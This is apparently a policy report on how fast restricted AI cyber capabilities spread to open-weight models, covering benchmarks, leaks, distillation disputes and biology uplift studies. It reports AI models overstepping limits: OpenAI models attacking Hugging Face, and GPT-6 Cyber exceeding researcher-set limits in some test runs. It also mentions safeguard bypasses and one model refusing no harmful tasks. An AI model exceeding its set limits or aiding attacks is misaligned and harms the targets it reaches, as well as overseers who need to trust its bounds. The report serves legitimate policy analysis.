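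Epoch AI measures a shorter lag on its general index, which combines tests of many abilities. That lag was about three months up to October 2025 and has been about four since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Epoch's figure for computer security at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A bank that planned its defences using the general figure would expect open models to reach a given level of hacking skill two or three months before they did.

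### Who matched Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

By the middle of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also taken over the whole simulated network in its best attempt, The Decoder reports. A second closed developer therefore needed less than six weeks to reach this result. That is too little time to build such a model from scratch, so OpenAI was almost certainly well into development before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had only roughly matched Anthropic, which had meanwhile given its partners a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished in six of ten attempts. That version also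 solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no other model had done. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

Open models were further behind. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag held, the abilities that closed models showed in April 2026 would reach open models between August and November.

On one measure, these capabilities reached an open model early. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published them. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, this is compatible with the three completions that Mythos Preview managed in April, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time could easily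 produce either result. But it is too low to be compatible with the version that Anthropic's partners used, because a model that succeeds 60% of the time would have only about a 0.2% chance of finishing at most once in ten attempts.

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was also closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's. Kimi K3 did even worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

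GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and wrote in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports their results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also took control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks from a harder Anthropic test, on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed every time.

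Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended its restrictions by predicting that such abilities would spread, so it had reasons to emphasise the match. Other assessments were mixed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Counting back from August, that is roughly their level in April 2026. Barry's estimate of six to seven months would put it at their January or February level, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical.

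Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified, also varied with the test. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is far above the 12% that Anthropic measured for it, probably because the benchmark also gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% without completing a single attack.

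The table shows how much the lag depends on the test. Some of the lags are simple subtractions of release dates.

| Test | Open model | Closed model roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 months |
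| The Last Ones, first completion | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under 4 months |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch's security index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Trend of closed models | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the matches may reflect memory as well as skill. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code. Memorised code had helped GLM-5.3 in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It helped closed models too, so it need not bias a comparison. But a later model's training data can include more public discussion of the flaws used in an old test, which could make the lag look shorter than it is.

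The forecast therefore came true for some tasks, but there is no good evidence that an open model had matched Mythos Preview at everything by November. Closed models had meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected network that, unlike The Last Ones, contained no deliberately planted route of attack.

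### Cheaper models and costly copies

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how other developers catch up partly because a given ability gets cheaper to produce. Estimates of how much cheaper vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. At the central estimate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in two years, compared with about $30 million at the slow end of the range and less than $4 million at the fast end. These figures exclude any fall in chip prices.

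The price of using a model has fallen even less evenly. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so part of this fall may not come from greater efficiency.

A developer can sometimes catch up without building a new model. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its security skills from further training on longer and more varied tasks. The two releases were about two months apart. The time and money needed can also fall quickly for leading models. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's better protected network, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to succeed, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

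Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes one byte, a single copy needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. One copy can work on many tasks at once, but each task adds computation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run processed 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second. Ten thousand similar attacks at once would require 13 million tokens a second, which only a large data centre could supply.

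Money is less of an obstacle. At GLM-5.2's prices, 10,000 long attempts on a network would cost about $460,000, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. A single attack can cost very little. In a test Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack for $20.40. It took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work. A shortage of computing can limit how many people are attacked at once, but it will not protect a particular victim.

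### What a few months are worth

AISI argues that the lag is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. How useful that time is depends on how long each stage of the defence takes. If defenders need one month to get access to the closed model, two to find and repair the flaws, and three to get users to install the repairs, they need six months in total. With a lag of five months, the last users would install the repairs a month too late, but with a lag of seven they would have a month to spare. Whether NIST or Epoch is right about GLM-5.3 could therefore matter a good deal.

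The lags measured in 2026 all fall between about three and eight months, which makes them more dependable than a constant arrival rate would be. With a constant rate and an average wait of five and a half months, there would be a 17% chance that the ability arrived within the first month and an 11% chance that it took more than a year. If this pattern continues, a holder can rely on the first few months but is unlikely to get a full year. Few models have been measured, though, and the lag also depends on other developers' decisions. For example, OpenAI could have ended it in May by publishing the weights of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

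Anthropic's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw does not repair it, so this figure does not show how many users were safe by August. Defenders outside the programme gained less. Anthropic widened access to its restricted models only in October, weeks after a small security firm could have downloaded GLM-5.3. When Z.ai launched that model, it argued that advanced tools should be available to smaller security teams and to people who maintain free software.

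Those teams do use open models. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the company Tenzai won a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks with help from Z.ai's models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's argument is more convincing for hospitals, which often run old equipment they can't easily update, while Delangue's is more convincing for a browser, since its maker can repair it for everyone at once.

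SaferAI's tests also point to a problem with using the lag to judge when criminals gain a capability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test. AISI and CAISI usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability, but criminals cannot do that. For a criminal who cannot get past the safeguards, an open model may be the first useful one, even if a closed equivalent has existed for a long time. This depends on how strong the safeguards are, and researchers have found hundreds of ways around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

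The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has doubted that the delay was worth much. He argued in the autumn of 2026 that if Mythos Preview's weights had accidentally become public in April, the world would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A flood of reports of critical flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that an attack needs more than a flaw. In one test, GLM-5.3 built a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to attract visitors.

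The evidence from the quiet month and the busy October is inconclusive. Attackers may need longer than a month to adopt a new tool, and many of the October reports came from people who wanted the flaws repaired. Lambert's comparison also leaves out the flaws that Anthropic's partners repaired between April and August. Without that head start, the same model might have done more damage when it arrived.

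### Resilience or nonproliferation

People who agree on the length of the lag still disagree about how to use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks society should use this time to strengthen its defences, because trying to stop the spread permanently would be unrealistic and would require intrusive controls. This approach works only if somebody recognises a dangerous ability when it first appears and the defences are ready before it becomes widely available.

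*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes how society can defend itself by making a harmful use less likely, protecting people from it when it occurs, or repairing the damage afterwards. Banks, for example, can warn customers about faked voices, require a second check before a large transfer, and refund people who are deceived. This approach requires harms that are limited enough to survive and repair, and institutions that act on a warning before anyone has been hurt.

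Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical of restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that governments cannot reliably stop the spread of AI models, and that trying to do so would concentrate power in a few companies and make society depend on those companies never failing. They would rather put defences where attacks take place, such as in email systems and software. Their position depends on attackers facing obstacles besides access to a model, as they do in Lambert's Firefox example, and on defenders benefiting from AI at least as much as attackers do.

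*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI to other technologies of mass destruction and argues for nonproliferation, with governments tracking powerful chips, protecting model weights from theft, and keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists. Nuclear controls succeeded largely because material was scarce, and chips could play a similar part because training a leading model takes an enormous number of them. The plan requires that few countries can build such models, that all of them agree not to publish the weights, and that older chips and better methods do not soon make the agreement irrelevant. GLM-5.3 is evidence that the second condition did not hold for computer security in 2026. Chinese developers do show some concern about the danger, however. Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for more safety work.

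CFG proposes a compromise: developers may publish a model's weights only if they can show that it is safe enough, while governments invest in public readiness. This would need an agreed test of what is safe enough and a way to stop developers from publishing models that fail it. Without such enforcement, a careful developer's restraint would work only until a less careful one caught up.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an adaptation buffer exists only while every developer with the ability keeps its weights private. Toner's plan therefore depends on nonproliferation for a few months, even though she rejects it as a permanent policy. A few months can help a great deal with software flaws. A much longer block is easier to justify where defences are slow to build, as with vaccines. AISI's figures cannot be used to estimate how long such a block would last, because the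 institute measured the lag only for computer security.

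## Restricted AI models that leaked, were copied or were matched

The open-weight lag measures how long an ability takes to spread, but not how. Since 2019, several AI developers have restricted models, and in most cases it is fairly clear whether other people took the model, copied it or built their own.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI published the smallest of GPT-2's four versions in February 2019 and withheld the rest, fearing that people would use them to produce spam and propaganda in bulk. It released the others in order of size over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

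Two graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced it and before OpenAI had released the full model. Neither had a background in language modelling. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Some of these groups also chose to release their versions in stages, so replication did not always make the model available to everyone.

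OpenAI and its partners used the nine months for research. People who rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10 gave the second-largest version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so withholding only the largest would have protected readers very little. A centre that studies extremism showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but thought this too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 texts come from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human writing, it would flag 95 of GPT-2's texts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

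When OpenAI published the largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The last three months of delay therefore served more to demonstrate the process than to protect against misuse.

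The feared misuse of GPT-2 did not visibly follow, but the block probably did little to prevent it, because several groups had the model by August and OpenAI still found no sign of misuse in November. More likely, GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth using for spam. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such programs wrote more reliably and coherently.

### LLaMA and the approved researchers

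A staged release depends on nobody passing on the model between stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI had intended to publish them anyway, so the leak only made them available earlier than planned.

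Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and did not plan to release it publicly. It gave the weights to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society on a case-by-case basis. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes LLaMA as the most powerful language model the public had yet obtained. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls the incident the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

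Al-Sibai infers in *Loose Lips*, from the way Meta distributed the model, that the leak most likely came from someone to whom Meta had given early access. Such a leak is unsurprising given the unilateralist's curse, since one person was enough to pass on the weights and every approval added another who could. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but this had no effect on those people had already downloaded.

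After LLaMA leaked, security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". It is hard to tell whether LLaMA caused any, because a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. Useful results are easier to find. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had made LLaMA run on an ordinary laptop, and Stanford researchers had turned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. They trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, an early case of distillation. But academics could apply to Meta for access to LLaMA, so Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak.

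Meta gave up the restriction in July 2023, when it released a better successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. The leak therefore made a downloadable model of this quality available at most four and a half months earlier, unless it also influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2.

### A reasoning method kept secret

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and did not publish its training method. But it disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones, and that o1 did better when it spent longer on a problem. Rivals therefore knew roughly what the approach was and that it worked.

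Ten weeks after OpenAI's o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper describing the method. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a demanding American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. The contest had 30 questions, so the difference is less than a fifth of a question.

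The central step of the published method is simple. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If four of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets *A* = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model a worked solution. DeepSeek reported that an experimental version, which learned to reason only from such rewards, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same contest.

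OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model may have included text written by such models. University researchers got the same kind of improvement as R1's in small models by training them with rewards alone. The method therefore works without copied reasoning, so R1 is better described as a rediscovery than a copy, even if copied text gave DeepSeek some help.

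Other people did learn directly from o1's answers, even though its full reasoning was hidden. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 scientific papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

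OpenAI's secrecy about o1 mainly protected its business, and the competitive loss the company feared came quickly. After January 2025, any developer with enough computing power could use DeepSeek's paper as a starting point for building a similar model.

### The allegations of copying

The accusations became much more detailed in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

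Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had gone through companies that resell access. The evidence it described included network addresses, account records and payment methods shared between accounts. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting data when it was detected, and when Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That behaviour is hard to explain as ordinary use, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its account.

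In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond. The same month, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen, and warned that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models on 30 September.

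OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users, going back to July, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so answers collected from July onwards could have contributed little to it, but they could have contributed more to its successor. In October, the news site The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody had published records that would prove this, and that similar answers alone do not establish copying.

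Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a broader reply, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that developers everywhere use distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company applies it to its own models, so the dispute is about permission and false identities. Fortune (2026) reported that even the line between theft and standard practice was contested.

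Chinese officials were more conciliatory. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called distillation an ordinary technique but said it was willing to act in cases of proven theft.

### How much copying explains

Anthropic argued in February that these developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models. It used this claim to defend American limits on chip sales to China. If Chinese models improve quickly because of copying, their progress is not evidence that the limits have failed. Anthropic's records may well prove that copying took place, but they cannot prove how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

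The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect on a model. If each one contained 2,000 tokens, sixteen million exchanges would hold 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15 trillion on which a developer might train a large model. But developers use such answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change how a model works. The Shanghai researchers used fewer than 11,000 examples.

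The Reuters investigation gives independent evidence that the practice is common. It found research by Alibaba staff who used OpenAI models to write training material, and a similar February 2026 paper by university researchers and staff of the delivery company Meituan. Reuters reported that American officials thought copying had contributed significantly to closing the gap, while sources in Chinese industry also credited better algorithms and model designs.

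Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, writes that the founder of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress. If so, the founder believed that copying would have saved time. Comparing ByteDance's models with Moonshot's would not isolate the effect of copying, because the companies also differ in money, staff and aims. The accused developers could measure that effect by training the same model with and without the copied answers, but they have no reason to do so in public.

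As with Besley and Prat's newspapers, a block by one AI company achieves much less when another offers nearly the same thing. Anthropic said that its new safeguards had reduced the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. According to people who spoke to reporters, the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were weaker. Suppose they had been taking 100 units of data from Anthropic. A 95% cut leaves five, but if they can get 80 from OpenAI, their total falls only to 85.

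### Mythos Preview and its uninvited users

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly than any of these models. Its partners were to repair their software before others matched the model. Anthropic kept the weights, so no partner could pass on a copy the way one of Meta's researchers probably did.

According to Bloomberg, a group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that information from an earlier leak at another company had helped the group. The group still had access at that point and had not been using it for cyberattacks. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had access before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did.

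Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It did not confirm that the access had happened. If Bloomberg was right, a few curious people with a connection to a contractor got past a restriction that kept out millions. Anthropic could still cut off their access, whereas Meta could not withdraw the LLaMA weights once they were on 4chan.

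The reported intrusion did no known damage, but in April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert, who doubts that a leak would have been so serious, thinks such language led the public and the federal government to see the model as a weapon. By late October, people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain but still repairing the flaws, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

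### What the partners repaired

Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos Preview, according to FoxxeLabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. A better test would compare partners with similar firms outside the programme. Mediafax describes a paper that attempts this for 13 large partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had excluded, the partners disclosed about 120% more flaws, or about 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. The partners' own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32.

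Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. If the base is the same, this is 11 to 12 extra flaws per firm each month. Over the four months from April to August, the 13 firms together would have disclosed about 1,900 extra flaws on the larger estimate and 600 on the smaller. Anthropic chose the partners and may have picked firms that were about to look harder for flaws anyway, which would exaggerate the effect.

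The smaller figure might be too low. Independent researchers who had earned rewards for finding flaws in the partners' software moved to other companies' products. If some of those companies were among the 26, the programme raised their counts and reduced the difference between the groups. In either case, the paper counts disclosed flaws rather than repaired ones, and does not show whether criminals would have found the same flaws.

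### Finding a flaw with and without directions

Some security researchers doubted that the restriction withheld much, because attackers had access to similar abilities elsewhere. A weaker model can recognise many serious flaws when someone shows it the relevant code, but choosing that code is a large part of finding flaws.

Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a flaw. A small model recognises the flaw nine times out of ten when shown that section, but wrongly reports a flaw in 2% of sound sections. In a test that uses only the flawed section, it looks almost as good as the best model. If it has to search the whole program, it produces about 200 false reports for the one real flaw, and somebody must check them all. A model that can confirm its own reports by building a working attack removes most of this work. Mythos Preview stood out partly because it could do this.

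By the autumn, an open model could do some of it too. Kumari reports that in tests for Anthropic, GLM-5.3 worked with human researchers and found several previously unknown flaws in part of a browser. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), Epoch AI tested how much directions help by giving GLM-5.3 access to changes in Firefox's public code, including security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, at a cost of about $1,000.

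The public fixes were a strong hint because they showed where the earlier flaws had been. But every attack also needed an unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found anew each time. The model needed directions for only part of the task. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it.

That flaw remained five months after Anthropic had helped Mozilla repair hundreds of others. Defenders who get a better model first can fix many flaws and still leave enough for an attacker to exploit, particularly when new versions of the software introduce more.

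### Limits on GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks. When it announced the model on 14 August, it withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use it, under controlled conditions. This arrangement closely resembled Anthropic's programme, but it ended when Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. A software maker can repair an urgent flaw in two weeks, but its customers can rarely install the repair in that time. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

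On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would limit access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions. It considered Astra much more capable at such tasks than its predecessor and was especially cautious after its models had attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Ordinary customers could still use Astra for other work, so OpenAI could block one ability without withdrawing the whole product. The restriction depends on OpenAI distinguishing defenders' requests from attackers' requests, which often look alike.

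On 5 November OpenAI released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers it had approved for security work. OpenAI describes it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a model that finds flaws and develops repairs while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Those limits were a response to the summer's break-ins. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without special safety instructions, the model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for the previous version.

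Before selling the model, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the internet's servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The article also relays a statement that the owners had received reports of all the flaws and repaired them. These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders had verified few of them.

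Some security researchers complained that OpenAI's restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards. Tests by the company Vals partly support them. In the harder of its two simulated break-ins, a restricted OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 goals and an open DeepSeek model reached 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Excluded defenders and attackers could therefore both get most of the performance for a fraction of the price. OpenAI has set up a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for governments and essential services with little money, which will help those defenders if OpenAI approves them quickly.

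### Leaks, rediscoveries and deliberate releases

The table gives the time from each developer's first announcement or limited release until others obtained the model or something similar.

| Model | What the developer withheld | How it arrived | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights of the larger versions | Rediscovery, then planned release | 6 months, then 9 | No misuse that OpenAI could find |
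| Stable Diffusion | Weights, temporarily | Leak | 12 days | Early end to a planned delay |
| LLaMA | Weights, from unapproved users | Leak | Days | Laptop versions; any spam hard to trace |
| o1 | Training method and full reasoning | Rediscovery, perhaps with some copying | 4 months | Rivals could use a published method |
| Mythos Preview | Use of the model | Reported intrusion | Same day | No known attacks |
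| Mythos Preview | Use of the model | Similar open model, GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months | Many flaws reported in October; cause unclear |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights, temporarily | Deliberate release | 2 weeks | Cheap attacks in tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | No full match known by early November | Over 2 months | Too early to judge |

Leaks ended these restrictions within days, while rivals took months to match the models. The two leaks of weights were permanent. A developer can avoid much of that danger by keeping the weights on its own machines, as Anthropic did. Intruders and copiers remain a risk, but the developer can shut them out when it finds them. It can't control a rival's research, so once the weights are safe, rivals determine how long the restriction lasts. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for open models is consistent with how long the restrictions on Mythos Preview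 and o1 lasted.

The months before an open model appeared helped defenders most when the developer had let them use the withheld model. Meta let approved researchers study LLaMA, but no email provider had a programme to prepare for the spam it might write. OpenAI's partners learned about GPT-2 and built an imperfect detector. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber could use the models' dangerous ability to remove the flaws an attacker would need. Small firms outside these programmes could not do this, and benefited only because fewer attackers had such a model during those months.

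## Experiments with people and with models whose knowledge was removed

Experiments can show what people would manage without an AI model, which the history of a restricted model cannot. Researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The difference is called the uplift, and it is the most that even a perfect block on the model could take away. Most of these experiments concern biology, where knowledge can do harm only after someone does hands-on work. In other experiments, researchers remove knowledge from a model and test whether it comes back.

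### Plans and written tests

The research organisation RAND ran an early experiment of this kind. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had small teams play attackers and write plans, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Walsh (2024) warned against treating this as conclusive. RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three, so each comparison depended on a handful of plans. The teams also used public chatbots that refused some requests, which means the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

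Written tests with later models gave a more worrying result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them.

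The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI averaged 28%, and the latest models by themselves averaged 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices apparently asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. About 90% of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted, so safeguards were not the main obstacle.

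### 153 novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Earlier hands-on experiments had been much shorter or involved at most ten people.

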